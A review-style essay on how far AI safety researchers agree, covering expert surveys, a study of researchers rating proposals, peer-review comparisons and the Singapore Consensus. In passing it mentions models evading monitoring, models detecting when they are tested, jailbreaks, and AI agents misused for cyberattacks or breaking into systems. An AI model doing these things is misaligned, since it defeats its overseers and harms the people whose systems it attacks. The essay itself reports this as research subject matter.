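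Research on agent foundations did continue. The 2025 entry lists ten outputs, and its named researchers include Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, both formerly of MIRI, and Alex Altair, whose group Dovetail had two people and $60,000 in announced funding in 2024. "Tiling agents" has its own heading for the first time, though MIRI researchers wrote about the problem in 2013. The problem concerns an agent that rewrites itself and needs to be sure that the new version will keep its goals. A related programme, Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, appears in all three editions with an estimated two or three people.

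These researchers are still debating what kind of subject they study. The outputs for 2025 include two essays, Altair's *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* and Wentworth's *What Is The Alignment Problem?*, whose titles would be unusual in a settled field. Demski is more hopeful. In a passage that Arb Research quotes at the end of the review, he describes a decade in which colleagues began with a sense of a common project and then drifted apart over matters of taste. That spring, he writes, his circle found that they had "arrived at a shared space". The circle is small and close, however, so its agreement is weak evidence about what outsiders would think.

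### Is the variety a fault?

One argument for more agreement on foundations is that disagreement wastes resources. Leech began the series because nobody can allocate money and people sensibly without knowing where they are already going. Unclear vocabulary is another problem. The 2024 edition reports a proposal by Peli Grietzer and Tushant Jha to stop using the word "alignment", because it has at least six meanings, among them preventing an AI takeover, making AI good at the tasks people specify, and strengthening human agency. Two teams can therefore both report progress on alignment with results that have no bearing on each other. The field's separation from universities may make this worse. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia and may have lost some of academia's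 strengths. One of these may be the habit of defining terms for sceptical outsiders.

But the obvious candidates for a consensus on foundations belong to particular schools. The website version, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), matches agendas to a list of problems drawn up by the researcher David Dalrymple. It matches 24 agendas to the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify, but only six to the problem that an AI system pursuing a goal has reason to resist correction. The reviewers call these problems "orthodox" but also "noncanonical", since they come from one view of the field. In 2024 they noted that iterative alignment, the largest agenda, implicitly questions the whole framing, so a consensus built on this list would exclude it.

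The disagreement comes from how hard people expect alignment to be. Iterative alignment suits an optimistic case, in which models' written reasoning is honest and they do not learn to deceive people without practice. AI control is designed for the worst case, in which models actively work against their users. Nobody yet knows which case is real, so it is reasonable for different groups to prepare for different ones. If everyone had chosen the optimistic approach and its assumptions failed, no alternative would be ready. Popular approaches can also produce poor results. Sparse coding, a way of splitting a model's internal activity into separate concepts, had more outputs than any other interpretability entry in 2025, but a Google DeepMind team gave it lower priority that year after poor results.

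The long lists also make the field look more evenly spread than it is. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work full time on iterative alignment, while no theory entry with an estimate has more than ten. The figures are rough (the 2023 estimate for iterative alignment was about 1,000), but the gap is too large for that to matter. Most of the industry funds iterative alignment, which also makes models easier to sell. The field's staffing has therefore already converged considerably, without the field first settling whether iterative alignment would work on much more capable systems.

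This weakens the case for merging the smaller agendas, which provide most of the insurance. It does not weaken the case for better records and clearer definitions, because a group can publish its failures and state its method's assumptions without giving up its approach. The reviewers' labels for optimistic and worst-case work are a modest start, but they are the reviewers' "best guess", and the researchers whose work is labelled might not accept them.

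## Whether experts agree when asked separately

Asking researchers separately tests agreement more directly than counting jobs, because staffing shows which work employers will pay for, and researchers may privately rank that work quite differently. When asked separately, specialists have mostly agreed that testing and monitoring AI systems is valuable. They have agreed much less about some of the main technical approaches, and hardly at all about which of two specific projects is better. But reviewers in much older sciences also disagree about specific projects, so disagreement at that level is a weaker sign of immaturity than it seems.

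### A survey of 105 research areas

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), produced for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on making AI reliable and secure. It left out governance so that it would cover only one kind of intervention. The survey went to 515 people, mainly those who had written the papers used as examples of each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people, or about one in ten, rated at least one area.

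Respondents chose the broad categories that matched their expertise, then rated their agreement with two statements about each area in those categories, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues called the average ratings "importance" and "tractability", and multiplied them to give each area a "promise" score out of 25.

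Experts rated work on evaluations highest. By the authors' count, six of the ten most promising areas were about better tests for dangerous capabilities. Theoretical work was rated lower. Embedded agency, a central topic in agent foundations, studies agents that are part of the world they reason about. It ranked 59th of the 76 areas with enough ratings to rank. This was partly because the questions asked what each area would achieve in two years, and a programme that needs ten years can hardly score well on that.

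An average can hide disagreement, so O'Brien and colleagues also published the variance of the ratings, which measures how spread out they are. The variance is the sum of the squared distances from the average, divided by one less than the number of ratings. If five people answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the average is 3, the squared distances add up to 10, and the variance is 10/4, or 2.5. If four people answer 4 and one answers 5, the variance is 0.2. The table lists the five areas with the most agreement and the six with the least. Its last column is the average of the variances for importance and tractability.

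| Area | Raters | Importance | Tractability | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 16 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 0.29 |
| Multi-agent security | 6–7 | 4.57 | 4.00 | 0.34 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 7–8 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 0.44 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 14–15 | 4.14 | 4.20 | 0.45 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 0.47 |
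| Hardware-integrated monitoring and verification | 6–7 | 3.57 | 3.50 | 1.93 |
| Tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing | 7 | 3.57 | 3.57 | 1.95 |
| Limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks | 5 | 3.60 | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| Data-centre security | 7 | 4.14 | 3.43 | 2.21 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 6–7 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 2.56 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 2.80 |

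Some of the contrast arises because ratings that average near the top of the scale have less room to vary, and the five areas with the most agreement all average at least 4 on both questions. But with an average of 4.4, the variance could be as high as about 2, so values below 0.5 do reflect real agreement.

The people who agreed were specialists in the areas they rated, so it is not very surprising that 16 people with expertise in testing models think hidden capabilities are worth looking for. But specialists don't always rate their own subject highly. Seven rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis, which tries to identify the concepts and computing steps inside a model. Their ratings averaged 3.43 with a variance of 2.95, as would ratings of 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1. Respondents largely agreed that validating interpretability methods is useful, but were sharply divided over feature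 and circuit analysis, one of the main methods such work would validate.

Four of the ten most disputed areas concern chips or data centres. Three are in the table, and the fourth is special chips for computing on encrypted data. Some proposals for enforcing rules on AI depend on chips that can report how people use them, so a split among the specialists would matter for policy. But these four areas don't necessarily represent four separate disputes. Seven people rated the importance of each area, and they were quite possibly the same seven, because respondents chose whole categories at a time. If so, one or two consistent sceptics could have produced most of the spread in all four.

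The ranking is also fragile because few people rated each area. The 105 areas received 546 assessments in all, or about five each. The top area, the study of how new capabilities emerge as models grow, averaged 5.00 for importance from three raters and 4.25 for tractability from four. If a fourth person had given it a 2 for importance, that average would have fallen to 4.25, and the area would have dropped from first place to a tie for eighth. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many.

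The survey's analysis excluded 29 areas, including all 20 under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, because two or fewer people had rated them on one of the questions. The original list was broad enough to satisfy Harding and Kirk-Giannini, but the answers mostly cover the narrower field that they criticise. The high threshold for severe harm may have put off specialists in discrimination or privacy, who rarely measure harm in deaths.

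O'Brien and colleagues also find it encouraging that all but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a score of 4 or more on both questions. This is evidence of optimism more than of agreement, because each respondent could have given high scores to a different area, such as the one they work on.

### Priorities among people worried about extinction

O'Brien and colleagues asked specialists about their own areas. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security answered a broader poll about how to divide resources across the whole effort to prevent catastrophe. The summit is a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders of work on extinction and similar risks. The organisers published the answers of the 59 respondents who gave permission.

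Respondents rated whether people working on these risks should devote more or less effort to various problems, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). They agreed most about AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize lasting power. It averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. Efforts to make the long-run future good, beyond ensuring that humanity survives, averaged +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI, which had been this community's central worry for years, averaged −0.14.

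The responses behind that last average varied with when people expected artificial general intelligence (AGI). The organisers had also asked when there would be an even chance of AGI, which they defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033. Respondents who gave 2032 or earlier leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those who gave later dates leaned clearly towards less. So part of what looks like a dispute over values is correlated with a dispute over when AGI will arrive, and those forecasts can eventually be checked against events.

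Estimates of the danger itself varied much more. Respondents put the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 at anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent and the middle half of answers between 14 and 50 per cent. Some of this spread comes from the wording, because two people could expect the same future but disagree about whether it counts as disempowerment. One respondent did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. Another doubted that most people control how they spend their time even today.

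Respondents could also name up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy. Only about 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options. This is consistent with the specialists' enthusiasm for evaluations, since O'Brien and colleagues had offered them only technical areas. The leaders may still have thought technical work important, because the question was about additional resources and technical research already had a large share.

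The main objection to the poll is about how its guests were chosen. One critic argued that the organisers had picked guests partly for holding views common in one cluster of the effective altruism movement, and had recommended memos by prominent members of that cluster to the guests before the poll. Several of the memos called for more attention to AI-enabled human takeover. The critic guessed that the cluster accounts for about 30 per cent of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. Another commenter listed groups that think differently, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers.

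An organiser accepted that the guests were a selected group, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic supposed. The meeting's website soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes, and many people had probably answered before reading them. This is a fair reply about the memos, but the sample was still unrepresentative. The critic also pointed out that the question about resources was ambiguous. Some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one problem means less for another, and others a budget that could grow.

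People who move in the same circles and read the same memos should agree more than the field as a whole, so the 43 votes for work on human takeover are weak evidence of a wider consensus. The group's disagreement is stronger evidence that the field is divided. Its members' estimates of the chance of disaster range from 5 to 95 per cent, and a broader sample would be unlikely to agree more closely.

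### Ten researchers judge 135 proposals

Broad areas are easier to agree on than projects. A funder who thinks evaluations are important still has to decide which of two evaluation projects to support. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), working at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, studied choices of this kind in *TASTE*. They wanted to test whether AI models could judge research proposals well enough to help automate safety research. They needed experts' judgements to mark the models' answers, but those judgements conflicted.

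Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, the non-profit Redwood Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had written for the fellowship programme. The model Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have led someone to each proposal. Baig and colleagues discarded the poor questions and added some of their own, which left 45. The model then wrote many proposals for each question, and after several rounds of selection three remained for each, 135 in total. One proposal, for example, would test whether a model becomes better at evading its monitoring system when it can observe that system, including the system's delays and other side effects.

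Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals. Four of them read the three proposals for each question and scored every proposal from 1, typical of a language model, to 5, worthy of a full-time alignment researcher. They also rated their confidence in their judgements on each question as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each researcher could revise their scores.

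The measure of agreement compares one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the pair who were not in that researcher's discussion, since discussion naturally brings two people's views closer together. Ties do not count, so choosing at random would produce 50 per cent agreement.

Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, they agreed 49 per cent of the time across all levels of confidence. Overall, discussion did not bring researchers closer to colleagues outside the conversation.

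Baig and colleagues then looked for judgements on which experts did agree. They first kept only those that a researcher had made with strong confidence after discussion, about a fifth of the total. Agreement on these was 68 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for strong-confidence judgements before discussion. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57 per cent, so the discussions seem to have raised agreement in a way that averaging did not. Medium-confidence judgements matched outsiders' only 42 per cent of the time after discussion.

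Baig and colleagues next counted only pairs of proposals that the researcher had scored at least 2 points apart, because they considered a gap between 2 and 4 more meaningful than one between 3 and 4. For proposals that answered the same question, this raised agreement to 83 per cent but left only 18 or so comparisons. To get more, they also compared proposals that answered different questions. Often no single outsider had scored both, so they took one outsider's score for each proposal and checked which was higher. On this measure, the 2-point rule raised agreement from 64 to 79 per cent.

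In their last filter, Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances. One proposal had appeared in 40 of the 166 remaining pairs, so its quality, or one person's opinion of it, could have dominated the results. The limit left 92 pairs, on which they estimate human agreement at 77 per cent. The choice of which pairs to drop was somewhat arbitrary, and when they dropped pairs at random instead, the estimate ranged from 70 to 82 per cent.

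These steps are reasonable for building a test, which needs questions with right answers. But the 77 per cent overstates agreement in the field, because it covers only cases in which someone felt sure and saw a large difference. Even the 68 per cent is unreliable, because it is based on about 60 comparisons. One researcher supplied 30 of them, and three of the ten researchers supplied none.

The researchers also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the conversation, as a reader pointed out in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*. A grant committee would probably take longer. More experience might also help, since some of the ten had been in the field for only months and sometimes judged work outside their speciality.

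The researchers may have agreed so little because the selection process had already removed the weak proposals, leaving ones that were unusually hard to tell apart. The fact that a model wrote the proposals is a less convincing explanation. In a separate exercise, the researchers compared the model's proposals with reworded human ones, without discussion or confidence ratings. They preferred each kind about half the time, and again agreed with one another only about half the time.

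### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations and had a language model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The most common cause, at 23 per cent, was different empirical expectations about, for example, how well a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI systems would behave. Another 21 per cent came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17 per cent, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent, one did not know of relevant earlier work. Confusing text and uncertainty over how well a proposal answered its question together made up 11 per cent, and the rest fitted no category.

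In one conversation about jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), a researcher favoured a simple project to check whether they leave detectable traces, which she thought was the natural first step. Her partner found it unoriginal and preferred a proposal that built on signs that jailbroken models sometimes lie. By the end, each understood the other's reasons, but neither changed their ranking.

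More time and better writing could remove perhaps a third of the disagreements, those caused by misreading, unclear text or unfamiliarity with earlier work. The two largest groups of disagreements would remain, and they resemble the division among research agendas, where researchers choose different methods because they expect alignment to be easy or hard. If the language model that sorted them did so correctly, that division affects even small four-month projects.

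AI models struggled to predict which proposals the researchers preferred. On the 92 filtered pairs, Fable 5 was the most accurate at 60 per cent, and nearly all the others were close to chance. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, which they had been instructed to ignore. Their judgments of which of two projects mattered more for safety correlated only weakly with the researchers' choices, while their ratings of novelty correlated moderately.

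Baig and colleagues point out that two of the models that scored near chance, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the best on general tests of AI agents. General progress in AI had evidently not carried over to this task. Still, luck can move a score on 92 pairs by about ten percentage points in either direction, so small differences between models mean little.

These results also don't show that models have worse judgement than individual researchers. The humans discussed the proposals before giving their final scores, while the models worked alone. When a reader raised this, one of the authors replied that it might be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Each "correct" answer is also one researcher's opinion, so even a perfect judge of research would get some answers wrong.

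### Reviewers in older fields

Experts in other fields also disagree when they judge the same work separately, so an agreement rate of 53 per cent is less damning than it may sound. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, sent 166 submitted papers to two independent committees. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 26 per cent. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23 per cent.

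To compare these figures with those from TASTE, both need to be adjusted for chance agreement. Each committee in 2014 rejected nearly three-quarters of the papers, so two committees choosing at random would have agreed on about 61 per cent of them, mostly by rejecting the same ones. The actual committees agreed on 74 per cent, which is a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

| Judgements | Agreement | Expected by chance | Share of the way from chance to perfect agreement |
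|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE, before discussion | 53% | 50% | 6% |
| TASTE, after discussion | 49% | 50% | none |
| TASTE, strong confidence after discussion | 68% | 50% | 36% |
| TASTE, filtered pairs | 77% | 50% | 54% |
| NeurIPS committees, 2014 | 74% | 61% | 33% |

When all judgements are counted, the safety researchers agreed far less than the conference committees did. On judgements the researchers had discussed and felt sure about, they agreed about as much as the committees. Neither comparison is quite fair. The committees had several reviewers for each paper, more time, and finished work with results, and their submissions included weak papers that were easy to reject. But the committees had to decide every case, while the 68 per cent figure leaves out every judgement that a researcher was less than sure about.

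Machine learning is a fairly young field, so studies of grant review in older fields make a better comparison. Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon (1981), in *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review*, had new reviewers assess 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The new reviews would have reversed about a quarter of the funding decisions, compared with half if the decisions had been made by coin toss. Even in solid-state physics, a field with an established paradigm, an applicant's chance of a grant depended heavily on who reviewed the proposal.

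Medical researchers can agree even less when the proposals are all good. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recruited 43 reviewers to judge 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, all of which had eventually won funding. The reviewers showed essentially no agreement about which were better. Something similar may have happened in TASTE, where the selection process had removed the worst proposals before anyone read them.

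Stephen Cole (1983) offered an explanation in *The Hierarchy of the Sciences?* He distinguished a science's core, the small body of theory and results that everyone in it accepts and teaches, from its research frontier, where researchers are still producing new work. He found that natural scientists agreed no more than social scientists about work at the frontier. If he was right, physics differs from a less mature field mainly in having a larger core.

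On this account, low agreement about new proposals is poor evidence that AI safety is immature, because new proposals are by definition part of the frontier. A better test would be to ask researchers separately which findings they accept as established and would expect a newcomer to learn. None of the three studies did this. O'Brien and colleagues came closest with their survey, but they asked which areas deserve work. Researchers can all want more work on evaluations because they agree that existing ones are inadequate.

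The reasons experts disagree may be more informative than how much they disagree. When two physicists disagree about whether a technique will work, somebody can usually try it. Some of the disputes in TASTE are like this, and a four-month project might settle them. Others are about how AI systems that do not exist yet will behave, so no experiment can settle them now. This makes such disputes harder to resolve in AI safety than in solid-state physics.

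### Progress where success has a number

Disagreement over which projects are best matters less when researchers share a measure of success. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, which, like TASTE, came through Anthropic's fellowship programme. They had AI agents try to reduce ten language-model faults that public benchmarks already measured, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods and data that would improve several safety scores at once without much damage to the model's general ability.

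The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat methods devised by 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Because the methods were chosen by score, no one had to agree beforehand on which idea was most promising.

Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found a similar pattern in general AI research. Models chose experiments and interpreted the results on eight open-ended research tasks, while a separate AI agent wrote the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Sherburn measured the models' judgement by how much computing they needed to match the best human attempt, so a researcher who reaches the same score with half the computing counts as twice as good. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with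 a wide margin of error (1.15 to 4.37), and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

Baig and colleagues, like Sherburn, describe their subject as research taste, but the two studies measured different parts of it. Sherburn gave the models a problem and a score to improve. The proposals in TASTE differed in which problem they addressed and what would count as solving it, and both the models and other experts could hardly predict an expert's judgments of them. The lack of an agreed score in TASTE is a likely reason for the contrast, but not the only possible one, because the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, Sherburn's models could run experiments and learn from the results.

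Measurable tasks may nonetheless take up a growing share of safety research, since they are the easiest to hand over to AI. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, welcomes this and wants the field to build more benchmarks, partly because anyone can check a numerical result, even one from an AI system that may be untrustworthy. frmsaul thinks handing over these tasks would free people to work out threats, design new measures and make sense of surprising results. But people would still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, and some questions cannot be measured, such as whether a safety technique will keep working in more intelligent models. The researchers in TASTE disagreed most often on predictions of that kind.

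## The Singapore Consensus on research priorities

In April 2025 and again in May 2026, Singapore's government brought together more than 100 researchers, company employees and officials to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Unlike the experts in the surveys and rating exercises, they worked on a shared text, which they published as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) and revised as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). People from rival companies and countries agreed on a long list of worthwhile topics, but there is much less evidence that they agreed on which topics matter most or which methods work best.

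### How the contributors reached agreement

A committee of eight scientists prepared the first draft. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, as well as Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They drew on the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of the evidence that Bengio chairs, and on 13 existing lists of priorities from companies, government institutes and academics. The organisers sent the draft to everyone attending the conference on 26 April 2025, and the writers revised it several times in response to written comments and discussion. They published the result on 8 May.

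The process in 2026 was similar. The committee grew to 14 members, including all eight from the year before, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. They worked at companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and at government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. Staff of four Chinese companies that had nobody on the 2025 list, Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, also took part. All contributors spoke for themselves, not for their employers.

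The 2025 contributors were a broader group than the guests at the Summit on Existential Security. They included Malo Bourgon of MIRI, which doubts that technical research will succeed in time, and Rumman Chowdhury, who is best known for work on algorithmic bias. But the organisers were looking for agreement, partly for political reasons. Tegmark told Euronews (2025) that an earlier summit in Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

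The organisers describe no vote, no minimum level of support for a topic and no procedure for recording objections. In practice, "consensus" seems to mean that nobody objected to a topic strongly enough for the writers to remove it. The International Organization for Standardization similarly defines consensus as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues, but its national members also vote on draft standards. In the 2025 edition, the contributors include a stricter method, the Delphi method, among ways to assess AI risks, but the organisers do not report using it for their own list. Experts using this method answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers after each one.

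The process for writing the Singapore Consensus favoured including topics. The writers tried to include suggestions from academia, industry and civil society, and the list had no fixed length or budget. Contributors therefore had little to lose by leaving in a colleague's topic, even if they thought it was a waste of money.

The 2025 contributors recorded one important disagreement among experts, about how likely humans are to lose control of AI within the next several years. Some considered it implausible and others likely. The 2026 edition's section on loss of control omits this point, although the wide range of estimates from the summit's guests suggests that experts had hardly converged since. The 2026 contributors acknowledge in their conclusion that not all of them agree on how to prioritise the research, but they do not say who disagreed or about what.

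### What changed between the editions

The 2025 Singapore Consensus divides technical research into three areas. Risk assessment estimates how severe and likely a harm is. Development covers deciding how a system should behave, building it and verifying the result. Control covers monitoring a system after its release and intervening when something goes wrong.

In 2026 the contributors added a fourth area, societal resilience, which prepares society for the failures and misuse that the other three do not prevent. Examples include reporting incidents, fixing software faster and checking orders for synthetic DNA. The contributors explained that a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. The change is smaller than it looks because resilience already had a short section in 2025, and much of the new area is work on tracking models, hardware and AI-made content that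 previously belonged to the control area.

The contributors linked most of their new or more urgent priorities to recent events, as the table shows. Open-weight models are models whose parameters anyone can download, and AI agents are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement.

| Development | Research that became more urgent |
|---|---|
| Anthropic reported largely automated cyberattacks that misused its model, and its later Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking | Harder tests of hacking ability, tools for defenders, faster repair of software |
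| Several developers could no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse | Studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker |
| Sexual deepfakes and AI-made child abuse images increased sharply | Filters for training data, safeguards that survive later changes to a model |
| Chatbots played a part in suicides and other mental health crises | Quick, broad checks for unknown risks before release |
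| Open-weight models came within 3 to 12 months of the best closed ones | Protections that users cannot easily remove |
| AI agents spread quickly and began to interact with one another online | Agent identification, monitoring, tests with several agents |
| Developers began using AI to supervise their own AI systems | Ways to check the supervising systems, measures of how far AI research is automated |

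This makes the list responsive but also ties it to harms that have already occurred or that current models make plausible. Slower theoretical work has become less prominent. The 2025 edition had a heading for corrigibility and agent foundations, but the 2026 edition does not. Corrigibility research studies how to build a capable system that lets authorised people change its goals or shut it down. The companion report on agents does include a principle called interruptibility, but its aim is a stop switch that the agent cannot tamper with, whereas corrigibility researchers want an agent that has no reason to tamper with the switch.

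Two other headings disappeared. One was metrology, the science of measurement, though the section on evaluations still covers many of the same problems. The other was model organisms, which are models in which researchers deliberately plant a fault to test whether safety methods detect it. In 2025 the contributors cited a survey that found too little work on model organisms. They explained what they added in 2026 but not what they dropped, so readers can't tell whether they lost interest, ran out of space or thought the work was complete. Leech's complaint about the field's poor record-keeping applies here too.

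### How mature the contributors think each area is

The 2026 Singapore Consensus adds short notes on recent progress, advantages and challenges to most sections. These notes are judgements rather than measurements and do not use a common scale, but they are more informative about the state of the field than the list of topics.

| Area | Assessment in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Preventing child sexual abuse material | Comparatively mature science, held back by a lack of standards and adoption, and by safeguards that users can strip out |
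| Secure access for outside evaluators | Solid academic agreement that deeper access allows closer scrutiny, but a gap between what is possible and what companies do |
| Auditing AI systems | Developing but still immature |
| Safety of organisations that run AI | Emerging understanding, with few audits |
| Effects on society | An emerging science that current research greatly neglects |
| Risk of losing control | More a matter of prediction than an empirical science |
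| Quantitative safety guarantees | Not yet practical for frontier systems |
| Managing AI agents | Uneven, with weak evidence on systems of several agents |

Child safety is probably more mature because the problem is unusually well defined. Most countries ban sexual images of children, and technology companies were detecting them before generative AI existed. Researchers can therefore agree on what a filter should catch and count what it misses. Even so, the contributors cite an estimate by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, that realistic AI-made abuse videos increased by over 26,000 per cent between 2024 and 2025. They blame widely available open models and companies without effective safeguards, which suggests that mature research doesn't prevent harm if developers fail to use it.

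The label also fits some parts of this work better than others. Filtering training data and detecting illegal images are well understood. Removing a model's ability to make such images is harder, because methods for making models "unlearn" an ability are often unreliable. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also train it further, which may restore abilities its developer removed.

Lawmakers and companies have adopted auditing before researchers have made it dependable. The Singapore Consensus describes tests of models' abilities as nearly universal and as a pillar of risk management. Laws and company policies already require developers to assess risks, and the results can determine whether a developer may release a system that cost billions of dollars. Yet the paper also says that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability, partly because some models can detect when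 they are being tested.

### Ten principles for AI agents

The 2026 contributors also wrote a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. It sets out ten principles, including keeping records of an agent's actions, being able to interrupt it and requiring human approval for important decisions. The contributors write that the practices and evidence behind the principles vary considerably in maturity.

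They describe "least privilege" as one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus. Under this principle, an agent receives only the permissions its current task requires, and those permissions change with the task. An agent that sorts email, for example, would not be able to delete files. This limits the damage if the agent malfunctions or an attacker takes it over.

The companion report gives examples from several countries and companies. Government bodies in Singapore and China recommend least privilege for agents. OpenAI runs its coding agent Codex in an isolated environment that, by default, blocks network access and lets the agent change only files in the current workspace. Anthropic argues that developers need to restrict both file and network access, because a compromised agent could otherwise use one to get around limits on the other. The Chinese company DeepSeek has built a platform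 for running agents in isolation. These examples don't make least privilege a legal requirement, and people who install an agent on their own computers can still give it far too much access.

Systems of several agents working together are much less well understood. One agent's mistake can grow as it spreads to others. Researchers have trained simpler systems to cooperate more reliably, but nobody has yet extended these techniques to frontier models.

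The companion report contains better evidence of agreement than the main list. It looks for practices that several organisations adopted or recommended independently, which is harder to achieve than approval of a shared draft. It still describes its findings as exploratory, because there are fewer such cases than in older areas of AI risk. Least privilege also came from computer security specialists in the 1970s rather than from AI safety research. Here, as with child safety, some of the firmest agreement in AI safety is on ideas borrowed from an established field.

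### What the agreement leaves open

The contributors hardly rank anything. A section for policymakers lists the directions that experts consider most urgent, but there are about 35 of them across seven policy areas. The section does not compare the areas or suggest how to divide a budget, so it would be little help to a funder who could afford only five projects.

The Singapore Consensus also avoids settling on shared terms. Both editions note that authors use "non-equivalent definitions", and the 2025 edition adds that it does not claim its own are better. On "alignment", the Consensus observes that much current research aims only to make AI behave as intended, because scientists do not know what goals, if any, today's models have. This allows people with different theories to sign the same text, though they may still disagree about whether good behaviour is proof of success.

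Both editions exclude policy research, so the agreement covers only technical research. This is a serious limit by the contributors' own account, since they wrote in 2026 that existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents and that a lack of scientific progress may not be the main obstacle to managing AI risks. They call for incentives, transparency and accountability, but do not try to agree on which policies would produce them.

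The contributors do sometimes compare methods. For open-weight models, they say that careful selection of training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove. They cite an experiment by Kyle O'Brien (not the O'Brien who led the expert survey) and colleagues, who removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. The model was then more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as models given safeguards after training. The best unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. The contributors still recommend more research on both methods.

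Elsewhere the text seems to hide disagreement. The 2026 edition recommends research on scalable oversight, in which weaker systems help to supervise stronger ones. The same section warns, as the 2025 edition did not, that this research is not uniquely useful for safety and could even increase the danger by helping developers build systems that people cannot monitor. The passage looks like a compromise between supporters and sceptics. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, chip features that let others check or limit how someone uses a chip, are among five priorities that the contributors consider relevant to every policy area. Nothing in the text suggests that these mechanisms are controversial, although they were among the subjects that most divided the specialists whom O'Brien and colleagues surveyed.

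The best argument for the Consensus is that some kinds of cooperation require agreement only on a topic. The Consensus gives particular attention to "areas of mutual interest", where competitors can share research with little harm to their own interests, as Boeing and Airbus do with safety information. AI companies could similarly share filters that remove child abuse images or instructions for biological weapons from training data, since no developer benefits from that material. Because staff of American and Chinese companies helped write the list, it is useful for finding such projects, even if it is too inclusive to guide a funder.

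Incident reporting is another example, and both editions recommend it. On 28 October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Like the contributors to the Consensus, Wong compared incident reporting with the way airlines and regulators learn from accidents and near misses. The Consensus may have had little to do with the proposal, which followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Wong suggested that countries first agree on common categories of incident and on what information to share. The contributors wrote the Consensus without shared definitions, but even a small pilot would need them.

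## Interpretability research and its change of aims

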